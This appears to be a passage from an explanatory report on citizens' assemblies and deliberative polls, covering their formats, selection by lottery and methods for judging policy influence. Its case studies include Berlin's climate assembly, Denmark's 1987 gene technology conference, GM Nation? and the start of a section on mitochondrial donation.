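# What citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls have changed in technology policy and in AI models

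## What are citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls?

Citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls are ways of finding out what ordinary people think about a public question after they have studied it. An organiser selects a group by lottery so that it roughly resembles the population, gives its members briefing papers and a chance to question experts, and has them discuss the question before they give a judgement. This group is called a mini-public. The body that sets it up and receives the result is called the commissioner, and is usually a government, parliament or regulator, and occasionally a company.

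The bodies that commission mini-publics have asked them about genetically modified food, nuclear power, climate policy and artificial intelligence. This report examines whether the recommendations became law, stopped a project or changed the written rules on which a developer trains its AI models, and why some results had an effect when others did not. Part of the reason is the format, since some mini-publics give ministers a list of agreed recommendations and others give them a shift in survey percentages.

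### The main formats

Česnulaitytė's *Models of representative deliberative processes* sorts 289 exercises held up to 2019 into twelve models. The averages below come from that work, which Česnulaitytė did for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy democracies. The last row uses the OECD's averages for the "citizens' dialogue", its nearest equivalent to the British public dialogue.

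| Format | Average size | Average meeting time | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens' assembly | 90 people | 18.8 days over 47 weeks | Detailed joint recommendations |
| Citizens' jury | 34 people | 4.1 days over 5 weeks | Joint recommendations, or a verdict on a set question |
| Consensus conference | 16 people | 4 days over 2 weeks | A joint report by the lay panel |
| Deliberative poll | 226 people | 1.6 days in a row | A measured change in opinion |
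| Public dialogue | 148 people | 2.1 days over 4 weeks | A report of views, reasons and broad ideas |

A citizens' assembly is the most elaborate of these. Members hear from experts, interest groups and people the decision would affect, weigh the options with the help of trained facilitators, and vote on recommendations. The report often records minority views as well. The average assembly had 90 members, but sizes ranged from 36 to 161, and the average is based on only six cases, most of them about electoral systems or constitutions. Česnulaitytė's *Key trends* puts the average cost of an assembly at about €1.8 million, compared with about €67,000 for a jury.

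The citizens' jury is an older format, which Ned Crosby devised in the United States in 1971 for 12 to 24 people meeting on three to six consecutive days. Canadian and Australian organisers later used somewhat larger groups and spread the meetings over several weekends. Some juries do return a verdict. In 2018, for example, health authorities in the Forest of Dean, in England, asked one to choose between possible locations for a hospital. The names are not used consistently, though. British organisers came to prefer "assembly" after a run of poorly regarded juries around 2000, and the OECD reclassified five British and Canadian "assemblies" as juries because of how they worked.

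In a consensus conference, which the Danish Board of Technology developed in 1987, the lay panel has more control over the evidence. Its members spend a preparatory weekend learning about the subject and writing questions for a panel of scientists, practitioners and policy makers. At the conference they question the experts and then withdraw to write a report, on which they normally have to reach consensus. They present the report to experts and politicians, who respond immediately, in front of the press.

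A deliberative poll measures how people's opinions change after they learn about and discuss an issue, without requiring them to agree. James Fishkin originated the method in 1988. According to Stanford University's *What is Deliberative Polling®?*, a random sample first answers a questionnaire. Its members then receive balanced briefing material, spend a weekend in moderated small groups, put questions to competing experts and politicians, and answer the same questionnaire again. At a 2009 poll with participants from all 27 countries then in the European Union, the share who wanted everything possible done about climate change, even at a cost to the economy, rose from 49 to 61 per cent. Stanford presents such shifts as the conclusions the wider public would reach if it were better informed, but that inference is only as good as the sample and the briefing. Discussion does not always change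 people's opinions, and can instead leave them with better reasons for the ones they already held.

Public dialogue is common in British science policy. Sciencewise's *The Government's Approach to Public Dialogue on Science and Technology* defines it as a two-way conversation with members of the public that informs policy makers' decisions. A typical dialogue at the Biotechnology and Biological Sciences Research Council (BBSRC), a research funder, consists of one or more workshops, an analysis of the discussions and a published report, according to BBSRC's *Public dialogue*. Government Science and Engineering's *Sciencewise bringing the public voice into science and policy making* (2026) describes a 2012 dialogue on preventing inherited mitochondrial disease that gathered the views of more than 1,000 people.

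### How many there have been

The OECD's *Innovative citizen participation* reports that the OECD's database holds 733 cases from 1979 to 2023 in 34 countries, with 96 per cent of the cases in OECD members. The OECD's *Citizen participation and deliberation* reports that, in member countries, more than 80,000 people had taken part by 2023 and the busiest year was 2021, with 62 cases.

These figures are minimums, because the OECD's 2020 study counted only exercises that a public authority had commissioned, that chose participants at random with demographic balancing, and that met face to face for at least a day. It counted 14 deliberative polls, while Stanford reports more than 150, because academics ran most of them without a public commissioner. Mehr Demokratie's *2025 review* (2026), which the pro-participation association published with the University of Wuppertal, puts the total for Germany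 alone at over 400. Organisers there launched or completed 76 in 2022, more than the OECD recorded across all its members in any single year.

Up to 2019, technology was one of the three most common subjects of national exercises, along with the environment and health, although Česnulaitytė found that it was most often the subject from 1995 to 2005. Of the 148 cases the OECD added for 2021 to 2023, 60 were about the environment.

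### Selection by lottery

Most organisers invite a large number of people at random, then draw the panel from those who volunteer. Suppose a government wants an assembly of 100. It posts 20,000 letters to random addresses, and 800 people volunteer. The organisers of Germany's assembly on nutrition also planned for 20,000 letters (*City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies*, 2025). The example's response rate of 4 per cent is within the typical range of 2 to 5 per cent given in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021).

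The 800 volunteers are older, better educated and more often from the capital than the country as a whole. So the organiser draws the 100 members at random, but so that the panel matches the census on sex, age, region and education. Practitioners call this stratification.

| Invented example | Share of population | Volunteers (of 800) | Seats (of 100) | Average chance of a seat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
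| Women | 51% | 400 | 51 | 13% |
| Men | 49% | 400 | 49 | 12% |
| Under 35 | 27% | 136 | 27 | 20% |
| 35 to 59 | 41% | 320 | 41 | 13% |
| 60 and over | 32% | 344 | 32 | 9% |
| Capital region | 25% | 280 | 25 | 9% |
| Other regions | 75% | 520 | 75 | 14% |
| Degree | 35% | 480 | 35 | 7% |
| No degree | 65% | 320 | 65 | 20% |

Graduates make up 60 per cent of the volunteers but 35 per cent of the panel. The drawback of this correction is that volunteers no longer have equal chances of selection. A volunteer without a degree is nearly three times as likely to get a seat as a graduate.

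The draw is difficult because all the conditions have to hold at once. Older software added people one at a time and passed over anyone who seemed likely to break a quota later. In one real pool of 1,727 volunteers for 110 seats, Flanigan and colleagues found that this gave at least one person a 0.03 per cent chance or less of being selected, compared with an average of 6.4 per cent. Their algorithm works out a set of panels that meet the quotas and assigns each a probability, so that the volunteer least likely to be selected has the highest chance the quotas allow. It then draws one panel. In the same pool, it raised the lowest chance to 2.6 per cent.

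Without quotas, an assembly's members are skewed in the same ways as its volunteers. Lisbon's citizens' assembly did not stratify its selection, and *Who Participates in Deliberative Democracy (and Does it Matter)?* found that its members more often had white-collar jobs and more formal education, much like elected politicians.

Stratification can't bring in the 19,200 people who never answered. The 65 panel members without degrees match the census, but all of them were willing to spend weekends discussing policy, and they may think differently from neighbours who threw the letter away. In a field experiment in Austria, Bechtold, Gangl and colleagues (2024), in *Representative Personalities?*, found that participants recruited with a standard invitation differed from the population in locus of control, a person's sense of how far their own actions determine what happens to them, which census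 quotas don't correct for. More people drop out after selection. Germann, in *Mini-Publics, (Lack of) Representativeness, and Legitimacy Beliefs*, cites a Belgian mini-public in which 3 per cent of those invited agreed to attend and only 70 per cent of those selected turned up.

Rikki Dean, a political scientist at the University of Southampton, said in Swissinfo's *Are citizens’ assemblies on the decline in an era of eroding democracy?* (2026) that a representative sample becomes hard to recruit if right-wing voters see assemblies as a left-wing project and stay away. Organisers can add a quota for attitudes. Climate Assembly UK balanced its members by their concern about climate change in 2020, while the French climate convention of the same period used only demographic criteria. A long-running British panel on energy demand included political views among its selection criteria, which assemblies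 have seldom done, according to *Citizen-informed scenarios to shape energy demand reduction strategies* (2026). The argument against such quotas is that a commissioner who adjusts the mix of opinions may be suspected of fixing the result.

People who don't take part in an assembly seem to care whether its members are representative. Germann asked 1,308 Irish residents to judge a hypothetical decision on a basic income that always went against their own preference. They rated the process as markedly fairer when a representative mini-public had advised parliament than when parliament acted alone. Over-representing graduates or people who disagreed with the respondent by five percentage points cut that gain roughly in half, and larger imbalances could erase it. However, respondents were told the exact size of the imbalance, which newspaper readers seldom learn.

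### Surveys, consultations and online votes

A deliberative poll is in effect two surveys with a weekend of study between them. An ordinary opinion survey may use just as good a sample, but people answer on the spot, using what they already know, and never have to explain their views to someone who disagrees.

An open consultation lets anyone respond. It can turn up evidence that officials missed, but respondents are disproportionately older, male, well educated, affluent and urban, and organised groups with a stake in the outcome tend to dominate. The OECD describes a trade-off between depth, which a small representative group can reach, and breadth, which most other forms of participation aim for.

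Online voting on statements is a newer hybrid. On a platform such as Polis, participants write short statements and vote to agree, disagree or pass on each other's. Software then sorts the voters into clusters and identifies the statements that several clusters support. This is cheap and can involve thousands of people. But nobody has to read evidence or answer an objection, and unless the organiser recruits a sample, the participants are whoever chose to join. Several AI developers' projects labelled "democratic" are closer to this, or to a survey, than to an assembly. Their results may be useful, but they are weak evidence of what an informed public would want.

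### From question to decision

Usually, a commissioner sets a question, and participants hear evidence, deliberate and produce a result. The commissioner then replies formally, decides whether to adopt the result and, if so, carries it out. The process can stall at any of these steps.

In 2014, Melbourne's city council asked a People's Panel of 43 residents for advice on its ten-year financial plan. The panel met six times over four months. The council considered the advice for seven months, accepted 10 of the 11 recommendations, and published them all, with its reasons, in an annex to the plan, according to Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė's chapter in the OECD study.

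Practice elsewhere is less consistent. An independent team normally picks the experts and the reading. Experts came to the meetings in 79 per cent of the cases for which Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė had data, but participants had the right to call for further information or speakers in only 35 per cent, so in many exercises they may have seen only the evidence the organiser selected. Assemblies most often decide by majority, while a common rule of thumb elsewhere is that about 80 per cent of members should be able to live with a recommendation. Authorities discussed the recommendations face to face with participants in two thirds of the roughly one hundred cases with data. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) describes a more formal arrangement in Ireland, where a parliamentary committee reviews an assembly's recommendations and reports to the government.

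Nearly all outputs are advisory. The commissioner may promise to respond to them, and sometimes must by law, but almost never agrees to be bound by them. The standard democratic justification is that voters can remove a minister who decides badly, but nobody can remove a panel drawn by lot. Advisory status also makes an exercise dependent on politicians from start to finish. In February 2026, the canton of Geneva cancelled an assembly due to begin in March after a majority in the cantonal parliament objected that it had no specific mandate. A thousand people had already registered. Julien Vrydagh, a social scientist at Hasselt University, told Swissinfo that assemblies "are always dependent on the goodwill of politicians".

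It is hard to say how often the goodwill lasts until implementation. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė could find data for only 55 cases, about a fifth of their collection. Authorities carried out more than half of the recommendations in 76 per cent of these cases, all of them in 36 per cent, and none in 11 per cent. Those rates are high, but an authority that acted on its panel's advice has more reason to publish a record than one that shelved it. The figures also don't distinguish proposals that the authority was going to adopt anyway from those it would never have considered without the panel.

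## How can anyone tell whether an assembly changed a decision?

The OECD's high implementation rates measure how often later action matched a panel's advice. Pfeffer (2026), in *Do Minipublics Enhance Effective Democratic Decision-Making*, quotes the scholar Hendriks, who wrote that such success rates "should make us alert as to what is exactly being counted". To show that a panel made a difference, researchers have to work out what the government would have done without it, and most studies do not include this comparison.

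### Three places to look for an effect

Jacquet and Van der Does (2020), in *Deliberation and Policy-Making*, reviewed 131 English-language academic publications from before 2019 and sorted them by what each treated as a consequence of a mini-public. They found three approaches, and most publications used more than one.

In 105 publications, researchers tested for congruence, meaning they compared the recommendations with later policy. One of these studies traced a change in Dutch health policy on prenatal genetic testing to the output of a mini-public.

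Consideration, which featured in 128 publications, means whether anyone took notice of an assembly while making policy. Researchers looked for it in parliaments and administrations (112 publications) and in public debate (91), and an assembly can get attention in one but not the other. A citizens' panel on energy and climate in Alberta, Canada, got almost no media attention, but the local council and its officials studied the panel's report carefully when they discussed a new energy strategy.

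Only 16 publications looked for structural change, a lasting shift in the rules or habits of a policy field. Canadian authorities held six citizens' juries on transplanting animal organs, tissues and cells into people. No clear policy change followed, and the recommendations played no part in decision-making. But researchers who interviewed those involved a decade later found that public servants had learned how to run such exercises, had come to think more highly of them, and had developed standard procedures for involving the public. The count is probably low partly because few researchers follow up after ten years.

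### Why a match can mislead

A match between an assembly's recommendations and later policy overstates the assembly's influence when the government was going to act anyway. After a deliberative poll on energy in Canada, policy reflected what participants had favoured. But Jacquet and Van der Does cite a close study which concluded that bargaining between politicians and interest groups had produced the decision, and that the poll had contributed only marginally.

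Comparing texts can also miss real effects. If a government is about to drop a plan and an assembly's support persuades it to keep the plan, the policy is the same before and after, so a comparison shows no change. Pfeffer gives the example of a recommendation in Berlin that backed an existing plan to stop extending a highway.

A rejected proposal may also have effects that a count of adopted recommendations misses, such as changing what politicians have to talk about. During the French climate convention, public argument moved from whether the government could justify a fuel tax to why it wasn't adopting the convention's proposals. Officials sometimes return to old reports when an opportunity comes up, so a proposal that fails this year may come back under a different minister.

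Some results are too vague to compare with policy decisions. Researchers who studied Europe-wide mini-publics held in 2006 and 2007 could not assess whether policy matched the results, because the results contained no precise recommendations. Deliberative polls often raise a similar problem, since a researcher first has to decide which policy a shift in percentages supports.

### What would have happened otherwise?

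Pfeffer and seven co-authors built a method to test whether the authority would have made the same decision, in the same form and at the same time, if the assembly had never met. They extended earlier work by Julien Vrydagh, who had added prior plans and interviews to the usual comparison of texts. Their method is a form of process tracing, in which a researcher reconstructs how a decision came about and checks whether the evidence fits one explanation better than the alternatives.

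An experiment would give clearer evidence, but according to Pfeffer nobody has run a field experiment on a governance process. Statistics can help where the same procedure is repeated many times. In 1982 Rosener analysed 1,816 public hearings and found that what citizens said affected how often officials approved proposals, whatever the agency's staff had recommended. This is good evidence of an average effect, but it doesn't show which decision a particular panel changed.

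For example, Berlin's climate assembly recommended that the city renovate buildings as soon as possible to save energy, starting with those most in need.

1. *The plan before the assembly.* The researcher collects what the government had already decided or announced. If the recommendation is in there, it isn't new, and the inquiry normally stops. Berlin had said it would consider how badly buildings needed renovation, but also the cost and whether the work would pay. The assembly's proposal went further than that.
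2. *The recommendation and the decision.* The researcher checks whether policy then moved towards the recommendation. It did. Berlin announced that it would give priority to the least efficient buildings, and a study that only compared texts could have recorded a success here.
3. *The documents and interviews.* The researcher asks officials who worked on the policy what they would have decided without the assembly, and how the recommendation reached them. In this case no official confirmed an effect.
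4. *Rival explanations.* Renovating the worst buildings first was already an established idea. Federal funding schemes adopted it shortly afterwards, and there were plans for it at EU level. The researchers concluded that Berlin would probably have done the same without its assembly.

The third step depends on how much one can trust the evidence. Evidence supports the hypothesis that the recommendation caused the decision only if that evidence is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. The ratio P(E | H) / P(E | not H), where E is the evidence and H is the hypothesis, measures how strongly the evidence supports it. A minister's praise has a ratio close to 1, because ministers also praise panels they ignore.

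A hypothetical example shows why an official's confirmation is better evidence of influence than a minister's praise. Suppose one recommendation in ten affects a decision, and ministers praise 90 per cent of those and 80 per cent of the rest. Praise then raises the probability that a recommendation had an effect from 10 to 11 per cent. If an official confirms 60 per cent of real effects and wrongly confirms an effect in 5 per cent of the other cases, one confirmation raises the probability from 10 to 57 per cent, and a second, independent one raises it to 94 per cent.

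Pfeffer and co-authors sort evidence by the same logic, though without assigning numbers. They treat praise and promises as only suggestive, and novelty and change as normally necessary but not sufficient. They accept one credible official's confirmation as enough to establish influence, and several consistent ones strengthen the case. Judging by the invented numbers, accepting a single confirmation seems generous if most recommendations have no effect. The highway case shows that novelty and change aren't always necessary, so the interviewer began by asking each official whether any recommendation had made a difference.

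The researchers assume that officials would rather report influence than deny it, so when officials don't confirm an effect, they generally count that as evidence against one. Officials do sometimes deny influence. In *Are citizen juries and assemblies on climate change driving democratic climate policymaking*, a study of panels in Oxford and Leeds, many interviewees reported no direct impact, and some implied that focus groups could have served the same purpose.

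### The Berlin Climate Citizens' Assembly

The Berlin assembly grew out of a citizens' initiative. The climate and transport ministry of the Senate, the city-state's government, commissioned it. According to the city's climate council (KSR), the assembly's 100 members were aged 16 or over and came from a group of 2,800 people drawn by lot. They met eight times between April and June 2022, mainly to discuss transport, buildings and energy, and wrote 47 recommendations. The Senate had promised to answer each one and planned to use them in revising its main climate programme, BEK 2030.

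On paper, Berlin's revised programme included nearly all of the assembly's 47 recommendations. A committee of the city's parliament discussed the assembly's results in October, according to Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin's *Wortprotokoll UVK 19/13* (2022), and the Senate formally replied on 20 December. Senat von Berlin's *Stellungnahme des Senats zu den Empfehlungen des Berliner Klimabürger:innenrats* (2022) lists 31 recommendations as fully included and 12 as partly included, for a total of 43. RIFS, the research institute that advised the assembly, puts the total at 42 in *Berlin Senate Adopts Most of the Recommendations of the Citizens' Assembly*.

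The Senate claimed less influence for the assembly than its total suggests. It used the German verb *berücksichtigen*, "to take into account", and a government can truthfully say it has taken a recommendation into account even when the recommendation repeats its own draft. The Senate also wrote that the recommendations gave it a tailwind for the ambitious policy it had already set itself. It named renewable energy, building renovation and the replacement of fossil-fuel heating as strategies it was pursuing that the assembly "also" recommended.

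Pfeffer and co-authors compared the recommendations with policy documents from before and after the assembly, and contacted officials and other experts. They reached the following counts.

| What happened to the recommendation | Number (of 47) |
|---|---|
| The policy already existed or would have come anyway | 25 |
| The government ignored or rejected it | 14 |
| It changed a decision | 2 |
| It helped to change a decision, together with other causes | 2 |
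| The evidence was too uncertain to classify | 4 |

So 4 recommendations, or about 8 per cent, had some influence on a decision. Even if all the uncertain ones did too, the total would be 8 of 47, or 17 per cent, compared with the Senate's 91 per cent. The two accounts also differ on which recommendations match the programme. The Senate left out only 4, while the researchers coded 14 as ignored or rejected, so the Senate must have counted at least 10 of those 14 as wholly or partly included.

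The most notable effect was on cars. The assembly wanted all transport in the inner city to be emission-free by 2030, with a ban on combustion engines. The Senate had already agreed to the goal, but its plans were vague and the public was bitterly divided over them. One expert said the recommendation had led to more concrete steps and a timetable. Another had noticed the change and could imagine the assembly was the reason. However, the Senate refused to commit to 2030 and ignored a proposal to subsidise electric cars for people on low incomes.

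The other recommendation that changed a decision was much less ambitious. It asked Berlin to lobby the federal government for more money for climate-neutral heating and solar energy in apartment buildings. The Senate copied it into the programme almost word for word. No expert confirmed the effect, but the idea was new and cost next to nothing, and the researchers thought this combination unlikely without the assembly. They coded the lobbying recommendation as full influence and the inner-city recommendation as partial. Adding up such codes would therefore rank a promise to lobby above a step towards removing combustion engines from central Berlin.

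For the two shared effects, the researchers could not separate the assembly's contribution from other causes. In one case, the Senate already intended to make balcony solar panels easier to install but had treated this as a low priority. One expert said that the later funding programme would not have happened "had the BCA [the assembly] not provided the opportunity", but also credited public demand. A second expert doubted that the assembly had mattered much. In the other case, the assembly helped to add substance to a policy and break a political deadlock.

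These results fit the theory that assemblies work by encouraging hesitant policy makers, adding detail and breaking deadlocks. But the evidence is limited, and for breaking deadlocks it consists of one recommendation whose outcome had several causes. The researchers found no case in which the assembly stopped a plan, reversed the government's position or introduced an idea that policy makers had never seriously considered.

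The interview evidence is the study's main weakness. The researchers emailed 44 experts, but 34 declined or didn't reply, and they ended up with nine responses, including two informal phone calls and two emails. These responses let them check their reading of the documents for only 27 of the 47 recommendations. If only an official who didn't answer knew of an effect, the researchers probably recorded no effect, so their count of four may be too low. The finding that many recommendations overlapped with existing plans is stronger because much of it rests on documents. The study is still under review at a political science journal, which has asked for major revisions.

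Its definition of influence is also narrow. It counts only collective decisions made before the change of government that resulted from an early election in February 2023. The totals leave out the long discussions that the recommendations set off within and between ministries, as well as any effect on how the city later carried out its policies.

Dantscher's *How Deliberative Mini-Publics Influence Policy* makes a more basic objection to looking for simple cause and effect. Drawing on local climate assemblies in Germany between 2021 and 2023, it argues that a recommendation affects policy only when several conditions are met, including political allies, good timing and the absence of anyone able to block it. Berlin's recommendations arrived late in the revision of the climate programme and might have done better six months earlier, so its 8 per cent shouldn't be treated as a typical rate.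 Pfeffer and colleagues also found large differences between the six climate assemblies they compared. But even when the timing is favourable, an assembly isn't the cause of a decision that the authority would have made anyway.

### Following a recommendation through its filters

A recommendation can also change on its way through government. In *Mini-publics and policy impact analysis*, Poole and Elstub (2025) trace each recommendation and classify whether public authorities accepted, rejected, ignored or reconceptualised it. They call the process filtration, and try to establish what was dropped, where, how, by whom and why. The reconceptualised category is useful because a simple comparison of recommendations with policy doesn't classify these cases reliably. If officials keep a proposal's name but change its purpose, one researcher may code it as a match and another as a rejection.

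Poole and Elstub applied the method to the 2018 Citizens' Assembly on Social Care, which considered how England should fund adult social care. The subject was outside technology policy, but the assembly had two clear filters. Its 47 members deliberated for about 28 hours over two weekends, according to Involve. Two House of Commons committees had commissioned the assembly for a joint inquiry, and they weighed its recommendations alongside their other evidence, according to UK Parliament.

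The assembly seems to have passed this first filter well. In June 2018, the committees' spokesman told the Commons that the assembly members' views were "reflected throughout our report" (Parallel Parliament, 2018). The two committee chairs later credited the assembly with helping them agree a unanimous report (Betts and Wollaston, 2018, *How a Citizens' Assembly helped select committees find social care consensus*).

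After the committees reported, the government had to decide whether to act on the assembly's proposals. The minister, Caroline Dinenage, replied that the government had nothing to say until it published a policy paper that autumn, according to the Adam Smith Institute, a think tank. A researcher would therefore have called the assembly a success or seen no effect at all, depending on whether they read only the committees' report or only the minister's letter.

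Poole and Elstub worked from published material such as reports and official papers. Researchers can use these documents to see where a recommendation disappeared, even when officials won't talk. The documents are weaker evidence of whether a surviving recommendation changed anyone's mind. To judge that, researchers still need to ask what officials would have decided without the assembly.

### A scale of influence

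Five levels cover most of what can happen to a mini-public's result. Each needs different evidence.

| Level | Meaning | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| No reply | The authority never responded in public | A search of official records that finds no response |
| Reply | The authority answered or formally discussed the result | A letter, a debate or a point-by-point response |
| Match | A later decision agrees with all or part of a recommendation | A comparison of the recommendation with the decision |
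| Causal influence | The authority would not have made the decision, in that form or at that time, without the mini-public | Earlier plans, testimony from those involved and a check of rival explanations |
| Lasting effect | A decision or way of working that the mini-public brought about is still in place years later | Follow-up research, preferably after a change of government |

Cases don't have to pass through the levels in order. Canada's transplant juries had a lasting effect on how officials worked, even though policy didn't match their recommendations, and a government's policy can match a recommendation it never answered. Officials may also have responded privately in cases classed as "no reply". An Austrian consensus conference described by Jacquet and Van der Does is one of the clearer cases of no reply. Its recommendations went to parliament, but no debate or bill followed, and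 nobody referred to the conference after its closing ceremony.

Many cases stay at "match" because nobody has examined the earlier plans or interviewed the officials. Researchers did both in Berlin, where two recommendations count as causal influence and two more as influence alongside other causes. It is unknown whether any of the four had a lasting effect. *Wortprotokoll UK 19/21* (Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin, 2023) records that the revised climate programme was before a parliamentary committee in August 2023, six months after the study's cut-off and under a new government.

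## Did citizen panels change decisions on gene technology and genomics?

The Danish parliament more or less refused to fund gene technology on animals, but it is much less clear that a citizen panel was the reason. In the usual account, the refusal followed a lay panel's meeting at the 1987 consensus conference on gene technology in industry and agriculture. The link to a specific decision makes this conference a good test of the Danish conferences' reputation for changing policy. The sociologist Anthony Giddens wrote in 2007 that they had "directly influenced parliamentary decisions", a claim that *Nations at ease with radical knowledge* (Horst and Irwin, 2010) quotes and disputes.

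### Denmark's 1987 conference

In November 1986 Denmark's education minister, Bertel Haarder, proposed a biotechnology research programme worth 500 million kroner over four years. Parliament first debated it on 4 December (Folketinget, 1986). In their opening speeches, the spokespeople for the Social Democrats, the Conservatives, the Liberals and the Socialist People's Party all supported having a programme, and none asked to exclude work on animals.

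The exclusion appeared five months later, in the research committee's report of 7 May 1987, Folketinget's *Forslag til folketingsbeslutning om iværksættelse af et bioteknologisk forsknings- og udviklingsprogram* (1987). The committee wrote that the programme could not support experiments in the genetic manipulation of humans and higher animals, and that work on higher animals had to be limited to cells. This restricted only the programme's public funding and did not make the research illegal.

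When the proposal came back to Folketinget on 21 May, the Social Democrat Jytte Hilden welcomed the change, saying that at countless public meetings around the country she had seen audiences frightened out of their wits by the thought of fantasy animals. She said the exclusion had come about partly because members had had time for discussion. She did not mention the consensus conference in that speech.

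Elisabeth Bruun Olesen of the Left Socialists told members that the Board of Technology had "just" held a conference on gene technology. She said the participants had disagreed about the technology but shared doubts about it, after meeting so many unanswered questions and so much confusion among researchers and industry representatives. She used this as an argument against the whole programme, because her party wanted a proper public debate before the state paid for anything. But the government later reported to Folketinget that it had launched the programme and set up several research centres.

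Bruun Olesen described a panel united by uncertainty, which is different from a panel asking parliament for a particular funding rule. The conference was described as recent on 21 May, so it could have taken place before or after 7 May. If it came after, it can't have caused the exclusion. If it came before, committee members may well have heard about the panel's doubts, but their report doesn't mention the conference.

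There are also several other explanations. The committee had received a letter dated 10 March in which NOAH, an environmental group, objected to growth hormone for dairy cows and to cloning, and wanted the programme's money reserved for work without immediate commercial interest. Committee members had their own experience of public meetings. Denmark was also already cautious. According to Toft's *Denmark* (1996), a 1986 law had imposed a virtual ban on releasing genetically modified organisms after a heated debate in the mid-1980s. Even the extra money that the committee gave the Board for public information and technology assessment addressed a complaint the Socialist People's Party had made in December, that the original sum was too low for a population so unsure about the technology.

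The panel's worries matched the decision and may have added to pressure that was building anyway. That would fit the conclusions Simon Joss drew from surveying and interviewing members of the Danish parliament. *Danish consensus conferences as a model of participatory technology assessment* (Joss, 1998) argues that participation helps elected institutions assess a technology but doesn't replace their judgement, and that it is more likely to be effective where civil society is strong and articulate. Danish civil society was strong and articulate in 1987.

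Horst and Irwin are more sceptical about the Danish record as a whole. They found it very hard to identify conference recommendations that had gone directly into public policy. The Board was politically weak by the time they wrote. It had nearly closed in 2002, had lost much of its funding, and had last run a consensus conference in 2005. They think the conferences mainly served to act out a national ideal, in which ordinary people question experts and decisions serve the common good. That may be true, but it is a different claim from Giddens's and needs separate evidence.

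Britain tried the format in 1994, with the national consensus conference on plant biotechnology. The Science Museum and the BBSRC, a research funder, organised it for 16 lay people. Times Higher Education reported that the panel spent two weekends preparing seven questions for experts, then debated them for three days in front of the public and the media. The procedure was close to the Danish one, but it had no parliamentary sponsor. Neither organiser could change the law, and the BBSRC could do little more than change what it funded.

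Horst and Irwin warn against this kind of borrowing, in which organisers treat the conference as a self-contained tool and leave out the political system around it. *Democratising Agri-Biotechnology* (2009), a comparison of European exercises, cites an argument for engagement that "opens up" the range of possible decisions, after which choosing among them becomes a matter of democratic accountability. The 1994 panel could widen the range of options, but choosing among them requires an accountable body that is due to make a decision.

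### GM Nation?

Before deciding whether to allow commercial genetically modified (GM) crops, the British government paid for a national debate in 2003, called GM Nation? and run by an independent steering board. Margaret Beckett, the environment secretary, described it as a new way of involving the public in policy making, according to FarmingUK's *Margaret Becket responds to GM Nation? report*.

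Most of the consultation was open to anyone. The Open University gives estimates of 400 to 700 meetings across the UK and about 37,000 feedback forms. The organisers also recruited ten discussion groups, leaving out people who already knew a lot about GM or had been involved in the controversy. Each group met twice, at the beginning and end of the consultation. The organisers called these groups "narrow but deep", and they were the only part of the consultation that resembled a mini-public. The organisers used them to find out whether a silent majority thought differently from the people who came to the meetings.

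According to *Most Britons oppose GM crops*, an article on the anti-GM campaign site GMWatch, 54 per cent of the people who returned forms never wanted to see GM crops grown in the UK. Another 18 per cent would accept them if they could not contaminate other crops, and 13 per cent wanted more research before a decision. Only 2 per cent found them acceptable in any circumstances.

The steering board's report was more measured about the general population, concluding that people would prefer caution, with no go-ahead until there had been further trials, firm regulation and demonstrated benefits to society, as quoted in FoodNavigator's *GM Nation?* (2003). Caution and outright opposition might have led to the same decision in 2003, but trial results can persuade someone who wants more trials and probably not someone who never wants the crops grown.

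The report also found that attitudes hardened as people engaged more with the subject, and that there was little support for early commercialisation, according to Times Higher Education's *Better public understanding of GMOs leads to greater scepticism, finds UK study* (2003). The first finding is convincing only for people whom the organisers followed over time, because those with the strongest views were presumably the most willing to join the open part of the debate.

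According to the journalist Michael McCarthy, the Agricultural Biotechnology Council, which represented GM companies, claimed that campaign groups had orchestrated nearly 80 per cent of the 36,557 forms. If so, only about 7,000 or 8,000 came from people acting on their own. The debate's chairman, Malcolm Grant, rejected the claim.

For a better check, independent evaluators commissioned a survey from the polling company MORI just after the debate closed. MORI interviewed 1,363 people at home, using quotas to match the sample to the population. It found that 36 per cent opposed GM food, according to FoodNavigator's *British opposition to GM over-estimated, claims report* (2004). The rest were not necessarily in favour. Ipsos' *GM Food* reports that 85 per cent thought too little was known about the long-term effects on health, while 44 per cent agreed that GM crops could bring future benefits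 for the environment and 56 per cent saw possible benefits for developing countries. The survey's 36 per cent is not directly comparable with the form's 54 per cent, because the form asked about growing crops and the survey figure is about food. Still, the results broadly suggest that the public had mixed feelings and that the open debate attracted opponents.

The evaluators also wrote that many of the government's actions and statements at the time could have undermined the debate's credibility, and that this might partly explain the widespread cynicism about whether the debate would affect policy (quoted in GMWatch's *Debates on GM criticised*). Some participants had earlier called the debate "camouflage" for a decision that ministers had already taken.

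The hostile forms do not show that GM Nation? made a difference. That would take evidence that ministers refused or restricted something because of the debate, or that it changed a company's plans. Beckett promised to consider the findings together with a scientific review and a study of costs and benefits, so the government had three sets of advice when it made its decisions in 2004, and a cautious line on any particular crop could have come from any of them. The absence of GM crops from British fields is not good evidence of the debate's influence either, because a company may withdraw a crop for commercial reasons, whatever ministers have decided. Public hostility may well make a company pessimistic about sales, but the company could have learned about that hostility from retailers and ordinary market research.

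### Mitochondrial donation

Mitochondria, the structures that supply a cell with energy, carry a little DNA of their own. A child inherits this DNA from its mother, and faults in it can cause muscle weakness, blindness, heart failure and death. In mitochondrial donation, doctors move the mother's nuclear DNA into a donor's egg that has healthy mitochondria, either before or after fertilisation. The child then has nuclear DNA from its parents and mitochondrial DNA from the donor.

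This case is the best-documented route from a public exercise to a change in British law. The process began before the public was involved. In 2008 Parliament, anticipating scientific advances, gave ministers the power to allow the technique through regulations, according to the UK Government's *Innovative genetic treatment to prevent mitochondrial disease*. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which regulates fertility treatment, first reviewed the technique's safety and efficacy in April 2011.

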